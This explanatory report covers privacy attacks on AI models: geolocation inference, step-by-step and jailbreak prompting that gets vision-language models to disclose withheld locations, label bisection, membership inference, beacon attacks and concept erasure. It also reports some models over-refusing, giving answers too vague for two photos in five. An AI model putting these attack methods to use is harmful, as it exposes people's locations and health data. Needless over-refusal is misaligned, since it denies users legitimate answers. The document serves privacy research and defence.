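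This distinction is fairly easy to explain and test, and it prevents the simplest abuse, in which someone photographs a stranger and asks who it is. It doesn't stop a model from inferring facts about a person from the rest of the picture. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), Batuhan Tömekçe and colleagues tested models on photos in which the clues came from objects and surroundings instead of people. The best model inferred facts about the photos' owners, such as age, sex and occupation, with 77.6% accuracy. An assistant that refuses to name a face may still supply several such facts, and each correct one adds bits of identifying information.

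Someone who wants a name can also get it elsewhere. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected camera glasses to PimEyes, a public search engine for faces. PimEyes found other pictures of the people they met, a language model extracted names from the web pages where those pictures appeared, and online directories supplied home addresses. The language model did not need to recognise a face, so a rule against naming people in photos would not have prevented this identification.

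## Giving coarser answers: place names and yes-or-no labels

A provider can also allow a sensitive question but limit how precise the answer is. An assistant might say that a photo was taken in France but not on which street, and the hospital's model might rate a patient's risk as "high" or "low" without showing the score. An answer's level of detail is called its granularity.

### Where was this photo taken?

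Models that accept images can often locate a photo from its signs, buildings, plants and road markings. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,602 Google Street View images. The best one, OpenAI's o1, named the right country 84.5% of the time and the right city 14.2% of the time, with a median error of 183 km. Eight volunteers with little practice had a median error of more than 3,700 km.

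Personal photos can reveal more than photos of a random stretch of road. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a man who used selfies posted by a Japanese pop idol to work out where she lived, and then assaulted her. But working out where a photo was taken can also speed up disaster response, so a model that refused every question about location would be less useful.

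Mendes, Chen and colleagues tested a limit on location detail that an administrator sets in advance (*Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models*, 2024). They distinguished five levels: country, city, neighbourhood, exact place name and coordinates. A second model, the moderator, reads a conversation about a photo and blocks any answer that reveals something new at the forbidden level or a finer one. If the administrator allows only the country, the moderator must block a remark that the phone number on a food truck has a New Orleans area code, even if the user asked only about the truck's menu.

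When answers were limited to the country, the best moderator still let through enough detail for an outside mapping tool to locate 3% of the photos to within 20 km. At that rate, running a million photos through the system would expose 30,000 people. Exact place names were harder to moderate than cities, and specially trained moderators handled them best, but the researchers had to train a separate one for each level of detail. Even a permitted city name helps identify someone, since naming a city of 4 million supplies about 11 of the 33 bits needed to single out one person among the world's 8 billion.

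A fixed limit also treats a picture of a famous tower like a picture of someone's garden. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, tested whether models choose a suitable level by themselves. Their benchmark, VLM-GeoPrivacy, follows the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from. Trained annotators sorted 1,200 real photos into three levels:

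- withhold the location, or give something vaguer than a country
- name the country or city
- give the exact place

A tourist's picture of the Eiffel Tower replica in Las Vegas belongs at the exact level, because the photographer evidently meant to show the location. For photos of political protests, illegal acts or children, the default was to withhold the location. The researchers then asked 14 models where each photo was taken, and the table shows four of the models.

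| Model | Right level | Too precise | Too vague | Gave a location that it should have withheld | The same, after step-by-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 83.5% | 98.9% |
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% | 72.0% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% | 20.4% | 37.7% |

No model did better than o3's 49.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 protected privacy much better than the others, but largely by refusing, so it was also too vague about two photos in five. All the models came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may balance privacy and detail differently.

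The last column comes from conversations that asked for the country first, then the city, and so on. A curious user might do this without meaning harm. When Yang and colleagues hid a malicious instruction in a second image, o3 revealed only 19% of the locations it should have withheld, but it revealed almost all of them when asked step by step.

The annotators could judge only the photo, not the person asking. Someone who has forgotten where they took an old holiday picture should get a more precise answer than a stranger would, but the benchmark assigns the same level of precision to both.

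### What a probe finds that the answers leave out

When GPT-5 only had to choose a level from three options, with a summary of the annotators' rules, it was correct for 64.7% of the photos, compared with 45.3% when it answered the question. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap inside four small models that anyone can download.

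As a neural network processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Chen and colleagues recorded the hidden state at one layer just before each model began its answer. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the level the annotators had chosen. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The table shows how often each method matched the annotators on photos set aside for testing.

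| Model | Its own answers | Probe | Steered answers | Steered answers when given the right level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9% | 58.8% | 54.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 47.3% | 57.6% | 58.5% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 38.7% | 58.4% | 54.3% | 65.4% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.0% | 54.3% | 54.1% | 70.9% |

The annotators had assigned 98 of the 243 test photos to the most restrictive level, so a program that refused every question would have scored 40%. Three of the four unmodified models scored lower than that. The share of photos at that level is almost the same in the full benchmark, so o3's score of 49.7% is only about nine points higher than a program that always refused would get.

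Steering means changing a model's hidden states while it writes, without retraining it. The system works in three steps:

1. It averages the hidden states of the training photos at each level. The averages lie roughly in order along one direction, a, which runs from photos that permit an exact answer to photos that call for none.
2. For a new photo with hidden state h, it computes u = (h − h̄) · a, where h̄ is the average over all the training photos. A high u calls for more restraint, and two cut-off points turn it into one of the three levels.
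3. While the model writes, the system adds a fixed vector to the hidden state. To make the model withhold a location, it adds the average difference between answers that withheld one and answers that named a country or city. To get an exact answer, it adds a vector that points towards precise answers. For the middle level it adds nothing.

Steering made all four models more accurate and less likely to reveal too much, but their answers were still too precise for 17% to 31% of the photos. A written privacy policy in the prompt helped much less and mostly made the answers vaguer. Ordinary fine-tuning beat steering on Qwen3.5 and Llama, but it damaged InstructBLIP's other abilities. InstructBLIP's accuracy on general questions about images was 44% after fine-tuning, compared with 75% with steering.

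Chen and colleagues fitted the probe to the annotators' judgements, so it may have picked up cues that tend to go with those judgements, such as a crowd or a famous building. Training may not have linked these cues to how much the models should reveal, so the probe does not show that the models have learned the right level of detail but fail to apply it. The probe is also wrong about more than 40% of the photos. Still, a provider could use the signal without having to train the model to recognise such photos from scratch.

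Even when the researchers supplied the right level, between a quarter and a third of the answers missed it, as the last column of the table shows. The system does nothing for the middle level, which explains some of the misses. But the models also revealed a location for 13% to 44% of the photos where the system was steering them to withhold it. A written instruction to answer at the chosen level worked better than the added vectors for Qwen3.5 (65.4% against 58.5%) but worse for the other three models. If larger models follow such instructions at least as well, choosing the level will be harder than getting the model to answer at it.

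Chen and colleagues also tried the method on DoxBench, another set of photos, after recalculating the vectors for it. Accuracy rose for all four models, to between 30% and 44%. But the correct response to 65 of the 101 test photos was to withhold the location, so a model that refused every question would have scored 64%.

Someone determined to get a location can also attack the restriction directly. Wang and colleagues report that jailbreak prompts raised the rate at which models answered location questions to 100%. Their defence is a program that alters a photo before anyone posts it, in ways that people barely notice but that mislead models about the place. The alterations cut the share of photos placed within 1 km of their true location to below 5% on five commercial services, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. This defence works even against a model with no restrictions, but it doesn't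 protect photos already online, and a future model may not be misled by the alterations.

### Recovering a score from "high" and "low"

Asking models step-by-step questions produced more precise locations than asking a single question. A similar approach works on labels, where the attacker can calculate how much each question reveals.

Suppose the hospital's tool takes one patient's record and returns "high" if the estimated chance of death is above 0.5, and "low" otherwise. An insurer that holds Maria's record submits it and gets "high". It then submits copies that differ only in her age. If the tool returns "low" for age 0 and "high" for age 100, the label must switch somewhere between them. The insurer tries 50, then the middle of whichever half contains the switch, and so on. Each query halves the interval, so k queries locate the switching point to within 1/2^k of the range. Ten queries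 narrow it to 1/1,024 of the 100-year range, or about five weeks.

The distance from Maria's real age to the switching point reveals her score. Many medical risk models are logistic regressions, in which each input adds a fixed amount to the log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where p is the score, the x's are the inputs and the w's are their weights. The label switches where p is 0.5, which makes the left side zero. If each year of age adds w and the label switches t years below Maria's age, her log-odds must be wt.

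Suppose the label switches at 41, so t is 20. If the insurer knows from a published description of the model that w is 0.05, Maria's log-odds are 1.0 and her score is 0.73. The insurer can find this score to within about 0.001 with ten queries. If another patient's label switches after a change of only 5 years, that patient's score is 0.56. Even without knowing w, the insurer could rank the two patients by risk.

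More complex models don't follow such a simple formula, but their confidence in a label is usually high if the record needs a large change before the label switches. An attacker can therefore use the size of that change as a substitute for the missing confidence score.

### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data, much as Homer's method tested whether someone's DNA was in a pool. If the hospital trained a model only on patients with lung cancer, confirming that Maria's record was in the training data would likewise reveal her diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to fit the records they were trained on better than new ones.

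The simplest version needs only labels. The attacker guesses "member" whenever the model labels a record correctly. If half the tested records are members, the attacker is right with probability

½ + (accuracy on training records − accuracy on new records) / 2.

If a model is right about all its training records and 80% of new ones, this method is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

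Choquette-Choo, Tramer and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, did better by measuring how much they could alter a record before its label changed. Records from the training data tend to withstand larger alterations. The attack was as effective as attacks that could see the model's confidence scores, so hiding or blurring the scores does not conceal which records were in the training data. In the paper's 2020 version, the attack used 10,000 queries and came within four percentage points of score-based attacks on non-image data. All the attacks weakened as the training set grew.

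Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Chameleon*, showed that earlier label-only attacks were ineffective when the attacker could tolerate few false alarms. An attack can be right fairly often on average and still be unable to identify any one member with confidence. The *Chameleon* attack did much better, but it requires the attacker to add records to the training data. Another drawback of label-only attacks is the large number of queries, and *OSLO* (2024) presents an attack designed to need only one.

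Large language models are harder targets because they are trained on most texts only once or a few times. In *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that older label-only attacks did no better than chance on Pythia-6.9B. Their new attack uses only the text that a model produces. The attacker prompts the model to continue a passage and measures how close in meaning each predicted word is to the real one. A formula fitted on another model, whose probabilities are visible, then converts this closeness into an estimated probability. If the estimated probabilities are high, the passage was probably in the training data.

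The attack gives a passage from the training data a higher score than one from outside it 64% of the time. Attacks that use the real probabilities reached at most 66%, so hiding the probabilities made little difference here either. But none of these attacks gives strong evidence about a single text. When He and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of outside passages, they detected 4.9% of the training passages. At those rates, if one candidate in a hundred was in the training data, fewer than 5% of the attack's positive answers would be correct. Even these results may overstate the attacks' accuracy. Critics have pointed out that in some test sets the training passages are older than the outside passages, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

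A person's privacy may also depend more on whether a model has learned about them at all than on whether it has learned one exact text. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) therefore tests for entities instead of single passages, again using only the model's text output.

### Genomic beacons

Genetics researchers have built a service, called a beacon, that gives the coarsest possible answers. It replies only "yes" or "no" when asked whether anyone in a database carries a particular genetic variant. According to *Computational tools for genomic data de-identification*, the purpose is to help researchers find relevant data while keeping the people in it anonymous. The beacon network began in 2015, and *Aftermath of bustamante attack on genomic beacon service* counted 23 participating organisations two years later.

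Suyash Shringarpure and Carlos Bustamante showed in 2015 that these answers can reveal who is in the database. As in Homer's attack on pooled genetic data, the attacker already has the target's DNA profile. The attacker asks about variants the target carries and compares the number of "yes" answers with the number expected if the target were absent. In simulations, 5,000 queries were enough to detect a person in a beacon of 1,000 people. In a beacon of 65 people, 250 queries were enough.

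*The Portuguese Beacon* describes how Jean Louis Raisaro and colleagues later made the attack more efficient by asking about the target's rarest variants first. Everyone has two copies of most of the genome, so if a variant makes up a fraction f of all copies in the population, a beacon of n other people will say "yes" with probability

1 − (1 − f)^(2n).

A beacon with data from 1,000 people, not including the target, will almost certainly answer "yes" for a variant that makes up 1% of copies, so that answer gives the attacker almost no information. For a variant that makes up one copy in 10,000, the probability of a "yes" falls to 18%. If the target carries five such variants and people inherit them independently, a beacon without the target would answer "yes" to all five only about once in 5,000 cases. A single "no" almost proves that the target is absent, since a beacon that contained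 the target would answer "no" only after a sequencing error.

In this example, the answers to five well-chosen questions are strong evidence, although the original attack needed thousands of questions. The attacker needs good data on how common each variant is, which public databases supply. *Beacon Reconstruction Attack* describes a method that uses summary statistics to reconstruct the genomes in a beacon instead of only detecting whose they are.

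### What the defences cost

*The Portuguese Beacon* attributes the risk partly to the lack of query limits. Such limits are easy to impose and can defeat attacks that need many queries, such as 10,000 for each record, but they do little against efficient ones. Bisecting takes ten queries, the beacon example takes five, and *OSLO* aims for one. A limit low enough to stop these attacks would also stop most legitimate users, and an attacker with several accounts could get around it. The hospital could instead look for series of nearly identical records. This would catch a careless insurer, but an insurer that spread its queries over weeks and mixed them with genuine ones would be harder to catch.

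The hospital could also make some answers wrong on purpose. If the tool gives the wrong label 5% of the time, a bisecting attacker gets through ten queries without an error about 60% of the time. But if the tool draws new noise for each query, the attacker can ask every question three times and take the majority answer. This takes 30 queries and raises the chance of ten correct steps to 93%. Legitimate users who ask once still get a wrong answer 5% of the time.

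Adding noise during training protects only the training records. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only differential privacy or a strong penalty on large weights meaningfully reduced leaks about which records were in the training set.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, propose a defence for submitted records that borrows from research on making models robust. The system makes many copies of the record, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common label. Small differences between records then rarely affect the answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the most common label appears with probability p₁ and the next with probability p₂, a known theorem guarantees the same label for every record within a distance

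R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With two labels that appear 90% and 10% of the time, R is about 1.28σ. The system has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee can fail. Jin and colleagues allowed a 1% failure rate. An attacker trying to tell apart two records within that distance would then be right at most 50.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

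One test of smoothing used 100,000 health insurance records. The attacker knew that the model had labelled a person "high risk", knew everything about them except their age, and used bisection to find the youngest age that would still get that label. Without smoothing, the attacker could typically infer that the person was at least 36.5 years old. With the strongest smoothing, the attacker could infer only that they were at least 30, but the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 84.2% and each answer took 5,000 runs of the model. Weaker smoothing lowered the inferred minimum age by about four years, with an accuracy of 92.9%.

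The benefit is smaller than it seems, because Jin and colleagues measured it only for people labelled "high". If smoothing moves the switching point from 36.5 to 30 for people whose other details match, a "low" label reveals more than before, because it shows that someone is under 30 instead of under 36.5. Smoothing also doesn't stop the insurer from bisecting, since the smoothed label still switches at some value.

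Smoothing did much better against model inversion, an attack that reconstructs a typical training example. The attacker tried to recreate people's faces from a face-recognition model by repeatedly changing an image slightly and checking whether the label changed. The table compares three defences.

| Defence | Model's accuracy | Faces recreated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Random wrong labels | 95.4% | 71% |
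| Differentially private training, less noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| Differentially private training, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Smoothing, less noise | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, more noise | 95.0% | 17% |

Smoothing hides the small changes in the label that guide this attack, and here it took only 100 runs of the model per answer. The comparison with differential privacy is less informative than it looks, because the training runs had an ε of more than 3 million, which is too high to guarantee any privacy. Jin and colleagues also ran the attack with its recommended settings, and an attacker who knew about the smoothing might do better by making larger changes to the image.

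None of these defences reliably prevents someone from copying the model. An attacker can submit many varied records, collect the labels and train a new model to reproduce them. When Jin and colleagues tried this on an image classifier, smoothing made the copy less accurate, but it made the original less accurate too. The copy produces scores as well as labels, and the attacker can query it without limit, so the hospital's limit on queries no longer protects the patients whose records the attacker holds.

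## Switching off a category the model can still compute

Some providers withdraw a whole category of output, such as gender or emotion, and leave the rest of the service running. The model may still compute the attribute while producing its other answers. An ordinary user cannot tell such a model from one unable to compute the attribute, but the difference matters to anyone who can read the model's internal numbers.

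### What a gender classifier learns about identity

A neural network that classifies things has two parts. An encoder E turns the input x, such as a photo, into a list of numbers z = E(x), called a representation. A classifier C then turns z into the permitted answer. A provider that deletes an output changes C but not z.

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained networks for one simple task each, then tested what else about an input could be predicted from z, the network's internal representation of it. Their attacker sees z but not the original photo or record. This can happen when a phone runs the first part of a model, the encoder, and sends z to a company's server for the rest, a setup meant to keep the photo private. The attacker runs other photos with known attributes through the encoder and trains a small network to predict those attributes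 from z.

| Permitted task | Attribute outside the task | Right by guessing | Right from the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender of a face (second collection) | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Patient's mortality index above zero | Age, in nine bands | 16.0% | 32.5% |

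The gender classifier in the second row classified gender with 98.8% accuracy. The attacker identified the right person one time in three, about 24 times as often as by guessing. The last row is similar to the hospital's model. The researchers' data had no age column, yet predictions of age band from the representation were right twice as often as guesses.

Correlation between the task and the attribute explains little of this, since the pairs in the table score between 0.03 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Song and Shmatikov suggest instead that varied training data leads a network to learn general features that are useful for many tasks. In one test, they trained the gender classifier on faces of a single race. Its representation still revealed the race of new faces about 61% of the time, almost as often as when the classifier was trained on all races.

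The attack in the table required half as much labelled data as the original training set. Song and Shmatikov also tried to repurpose the models with less. They kept a model's early layers, attached a new classifier and trained the result on a set between 2% and 10% of the original size. For the 500 people, the smallest set came to two or three photos each. The repurposed model identified people more accurately than one trained from scratch on the same photos, by 7 percentage points with the smallest set and 15 with the next. On the medical records, repurposed models did slightly worse than those trained from scratch at three of the five sizes, although Song and Shmatikov write that repurposed models were always more accurate.

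### Why erasing an attribute damages the permitted task

A provider could try to remove the attribute from z itself, but this can force the model to make mistakes. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are old and half are young, and 40% of the old and 10% of the young will die. If the model's warnings must be independent of age, it has to flag the same share f of both groups. It will then be wrong about at least |0.40 − f| of the old patients and |0.10 − f| of the young ones. Whatever f is, that amounts to at least 15% of all patients, even for a model that could otherwise predict every death.

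This minimum is close to zero when the task and the attribute are almost uncorrelated, but erasure can still do damage because a network may use the same features for both. *MANCE* (2026) attributes this sharing partly to superposition, in which a network stores several concepts in overlapping sets of numbers. Changing those numbers to hide gender may then also make profession harder to predict.

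A common way to erase an attribute is to train the model against an opponent. A second network D tries to guess the attribute s from z, while E and C try to predict the permitted label y and make D fail:

min over E and C, max over D, of the average of γ log p(s | z) − log p(y | z).

A larger γ gives more weight to hiding the attribute. On tweets, this training cut accuracy on the permitted task, predicting the writer's age group, from 76% to 58%. The attacker could still identify the author among 151 users 34% of the time, down from 38%.

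Song and Shmatikov had more success with a method that penalises the information z carries about the attribute and about the input in general. They also tested a counterattack in which the attacker learns to convert the censored z back into something like the uncensored version.

| Attribute | Recovered before erasure | After erasure | After the counterattack | Task accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
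| Race | 62.2% | 53.3% | 54.3% | 2.2 |
| Which of 500 people | 33.7% | 10.6% | 16.4% | 1.1 |
| Kind of scene | 31.0% | 2.3% | 3.1% | 1.6 |
| Age band | 32.5% | 26.6% | 27.1% | 1.7 |

Erasure nearly worked for the scenes, with little loss of accuracy, so Song and Shmatikov's conclusion that it cannot prevent overlearning is too strong there, though it fits the other rows better. Erasing the last layer leaves the earlier ones available for repurposing. Light erasure at the first layer of the face model removed almost all the advantage of repurposing and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, but doubling the erasure strength γ made the model 45 points worse at its own task. The provider must also know in advance which attributes to hide and have training examples of them, so it could not have erased race from the model trained on one race.

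Later methods do better, but the trade-off remains. A linear probe, like the one that found the right level of location detail in models' hidden states, can only compute a weighted sum. If two numbers in z have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, no weighted sum of them separates the two groups, but their product does. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that existing erasure methods remain vulnerable to attackers that use nonlinear operations like this one. They propose erasing the attribute gradually, which preserved more of the useful content than earlier methods. Erasure removed less of that content from more capable models, whose representations keep different concepts further apart.

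*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports a trade-off on every dataset tested, including one of short biographies from which the researchers erased gender. Past a certain point, removing more dimensions hid little more about gender but hurt task performance much more. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee against nonlinear attackers, but the full guarantee assumes the method can perfectly reconstruct the original representation from the erased version and the attribute. A provider that can't meet this condition has to rely on tests, each of which shows only that a particular attacker failed.

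### Google and Microsoft withdraw face labels

Google and Microsoft changed what their services returned. In February 2020 Google's Cloud Vision service, which labels pictures for software developers, began to return "person" instead of "man" or "woman". A spokesperson told VentureBeat that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and that the old labels conflicted with Google's principle of avoiding unfair bias (VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*). Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder had recently found that commercial face analysis misclassified trans men about 30% of the time and non-binary people every time, according to Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis*.

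Microsoft went further in June 2022, announcing that its Face service would stop predicting emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. Existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using these outputs. The company explained in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that its work on emotion had raised questions about privacy and what "emotion" means. Arteching's *Microsoft phases out AI facial recognition tool that identifies emotion* quotes Sarah Bird, a Microsoft product manager, as saying that customers could misuse predictions of sensitive attributes for "stereotyping, discrimination, or unfair denial of services".

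Fortune (2022) reported that Microsoft kept the technology for its own accessibility tools, including Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to people with visual impairments. The company therefore still had models that could make these predictions. Customers whose applications Microsoft approved could still use face identification to match a face to a known person, but they could no longer get an estimate of the person's age. Assistants that describe strangers but refuse to name them follow the opposite rule.

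After each company withdrew a category of prediction, its rivals kept selling it. Microsoft supplied gender labels to existing customers for more than three years after Google stopped. Amazon's Rekognition continued to return a gender, an age range and emotions for each face, and Google's service still estimated whether a face showed joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. A developer who lost one supplier could send the same photos to another or run a free program such as DeepFace.

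How much this matters depends on the company's aim. Google wanted to stop producing labels it considered unfounded, and it could do that alone. Microsoft also wanted to prevent discrimination by its customers, and withdrawing a feature from one company's product is a weak way to do that. The attribute disappears from products whose makers don't care enough to replace it, but an employer determined to screen applicants by age can switch to another supplier. A legal ban, such as the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools, also binds the other suppliers.

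### Genetic reports after the FDA's letter to 23andMe

Consumer genetics provides the clearest evidence of what customers do when one supplier stops. In 2013, 23andMe sold a $99 saliva test with reports on 254 diseases and conditions. On 22 November, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered it to stop marketing the service until it had authorisation. In its *Warning Letter* (2013), the agency wrote that after more than 14 meetings and calls it still had no assurance that the tests worked. It was especially concerned about BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which some rare variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A false alarm could lead a woman to have unnecessary surgery, and a missed variant could leave her unaware of a real risk.

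On 5 December 2013, 23andMe announced that new customers would still get their ancestry results and raw data, but no health interpretations (Olena, *23andMe Steps Back*, 2013). The raw data is a file listing the customer's DNA letters at hundreds of thousands of sites. For $5, customers could upload it to Promethease, which compares each site with SNPedia, a public wiki of genetic research. By October 2014, Promethease was producing up to 500 reports a day, according to Techdirt's *Why The FDA Ban On Providing Health Reports Based On Personal Genomes Won't Work* (2014). An MIT Technology Review article that month described Promethease and similar sites as the largest suppliers of consumer genetic health services in the United States (excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project, *Personal genomics Wiki databases are next target for regulators*, 2014).

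Two surveys measured how many customers used such tools. In *Consumer use and response to online third‐party raw DNA interpretation services* (Wang, Cahill and colleagues, 2017), 321 of 478 people who had taken a consumer test (67%) had used an outside service to interpret the data, and 81% of those 321 had used Promethease. *Consumer genetic testing customers stretch their DNA data further* (Nelson, 2019) describes a survey of about 1,100 customers, in which 89% had downloaded their raw data and 94% of those had used an outside tool. In both surveys, slightly more than half of all customers had used Promethease.

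These shares are almost certainly too high for customers in general. Both teams recruited through social media, and Wang and colleagues advertised on a forum about Promethease. Nelson warns that her sample was probably unusually motivated. Still, the surveys show that people who wanted the health information found it easily, including many who had started with something else. In Nelson's survey, 56% of tool users had used both health tools and others, such as genealogy sites. One woman took her tests to trace relatives, heard of Promethease in Facebook groups about genealogy, and tried it because it cost only five dollars.

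### Errors in the raw data

The outside reports had the problem that worried the FDA. *Use of SNP chips to detect rare pathogenic variants* (Weedon, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) compared full sequencing with the kind of chip that consumer companies use, in 49,908 participants of UK Biobank, a large medical study. The chips were more than 99% accurate for common variants, but sequencing confirmed only 16% of their positive results for variants carried by fewer than about one person in 50,000.

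For dangerous BRCA variants, sequencing confirmed 37 of 889 positive results, or 4.2%. One chip, used for only 8% of the participants, produced most of the false positives. On the other chip, 17% of the positive results were correct. That share is still low because only about one participant in 470 carried these variants and the chip detected only a third of them, so false positives in one non-carrier out of 290 outnumbered the real cases. Together, the two chips missed 70 of the 107 people who had a BRCA variant that the chips were supposed to detect.

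Weedon and colleagues then checked 21 people who had posted their 23andMe files online. Twenty of the files listed at least one dangerous rare variant that the person did not have. Companies often check the variants they report to customers more carefully, but the raw file includes thousands of others that have not been checked this way.

*False-positive results released by direct-to-consumer genetic tests* (Tandy-Connor, Guiltinan and colleagues, 2018) reports a lower error rate, 40%, among 43 variants that doctors had sent to a clinical laboratory for confirmation. The variants were not a random sample, and they included 13 cases of BRCA variants that are relatively common in people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent, all of which the laboratory confirmed. There were also errors of interpretation. Companies or outside services had marked eight variants as increasing risk, but the laboratory considered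 seven harmless and one uncertain. One of the harmless variants appears in nearly a quarter of copies of its gene in the population.

*Test-takers' perspectives on consumer genetic testing for hereditary cancer risk* describes three people who received negative results from 23andMe but positive ones from Promethease. Clinical tests showed that all three positives were false. But one respondent to Wang and colleagues' survey discovered a BRCA1 mutation through Promethease and chose preventive surgery.

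This evidence doesn't show whether the FDA's order reduced harm overall. 23andMe had been sending health reports to every customer, and after the order customers had to look for them elsewhere. This probably spared many less curious people a confusing result, but no study compared the number of false alarms before and after. Customers who did look used tools that relied on unchecked data instead of a company the FDA could supervise. In April 2017 the agency allowed 23andMe to report genetic risks for ten conditions, which gave customers a supervised source for some of what they wanted.

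### Embryo data sent abroad

UK fertility clinics now face a similar problem. By law they may test embryos only for listed serious conditions, such as Huntington's disease. They may not choose embryos by polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict traits such as height or intelligence. But clinics routinely check embryos for missing or extra chromosomes, and that test produces genetic data.

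The Guardian's *UK IVF couples use legal loophole to rank embryos* reported in December 2025 that some patients had demanded this data under data protection law and sent it abroad. Herasight, a US company, charges $50,000 to score any number of embryos and confirmed that it had worked with families treated in the UK. It predicts an average gain of six IQ points when a couple chooses among five embryos. The European Society of Genetics has called using such scores to choose embryos "unproven and unethical". Another company, Nucleus Genomics, predicts embryos' height, body mass index and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*.

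The UK regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), has tried to close this route. In *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK*, it argues that patients have no automatic right to an embryo's full raw data, because data that cannot lawfully guide treatment is not the patient's personal data. If that is right, clinics can refuse to release it. Progress Educational Trust's *PGT-P in the UK* replies that neither the courts nor the UK's data protection regulator has settled the question. Another article from the same charity, *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*, asserts that a laboratory would have broken the law by refusing one such request.

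The HFEA also forbids clinics to choose an embryo on the basis of these scores. This gives it a control the FDA lacked, because parents need a clinic to transfer an embryo, whereas a person can read a Promethease report at home. The HFEA's rule is still hard to enforce, because clinics' consent forms routinely ask patients which embryo they prefer, and a couple can name one without giving a reason. Cristina Hickman, who founded a London clinic, told the Guardian that she doubted a judge would make a patient accept a different embryo. Couples can also go abroad for the whole treatment, which the HFEA accepts it cannot stop.

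### When a withdrawn category stays unavailable

Someone who wants a withdrawn prediction can train a new classifier on the model's representation, give the raw data to another program, or go to a supplier that collects fresh data. Switching off a category works only if they can do none of these.

Suppose the hospital stops its model from predicting which patients misuse alcohol. This works against an outsider who sees only ward averages, because they have neither the patients' records nor the model's representations of them, provided no other organisation holds similar data about the patients. It fails against an insurer that already has Maria's medical record and can run its own model on it. It also fails if the hospital lets others download the model, because they can then compute the representation of any record they hold.

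## Permitted predictions used for decisions they were not made for

Switching off one category of output leaves other predictions available, and people can misuse those without attacking the system. Providers often allow a weak or preliminary prediction because they expect a more careful check to follow. A user under pressure may skip the check and treat the prediction as the final answer. The system has then released only permitted output, but the reason for permitting it no longer holds. The bed manager who treated a ward average as each patient's own risk made a similar mistake.

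### Stroke software that may only reorder the queue

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries and a common cause of stroke. Because treatment is urgent, many hospitals run software that checks brain scans as they arrive and sends an alert when it detects a possible blockage. The FDA cleared these programs only for triage, that is, to help decide which scans a radiologist reads first. Radiologists are still supposed to read every scan, flagged or not. If the software misses a blockage, the scan stays in its normal place in the queue and the patient loses some time.

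The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, cited information from real-world use suggesting that some hospitals "may not be aware" of this limit. The agency warned that doctors who relied on the software for a diagnosis could misdiagnose patients, causing injury or death. The letter gives no rate of misuse and describes no injured patient, so it doesn't show how common the problem was. In July 2023 the FDA added a new accuracy study to the letter and left its advice unchanged.

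The American College of Radiology (2023) explained how the check can be skipped. Manufacturers usually supply a phone app that sends the software's result to the doctors who decide on treatment, and the result can reach them before a radiologist has looked at the scan. The app gives little or no warning that it is for triage only. The danger is greatest when no expert radiologist is available to read the scan at once. The college represents radiologists and has an interest in keeping them involved, but its account is plausible and doesn't depend on anyone being careless. Use of the software had grown after Medicare, the US public health insurer, began paying for it in 2020, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review*.

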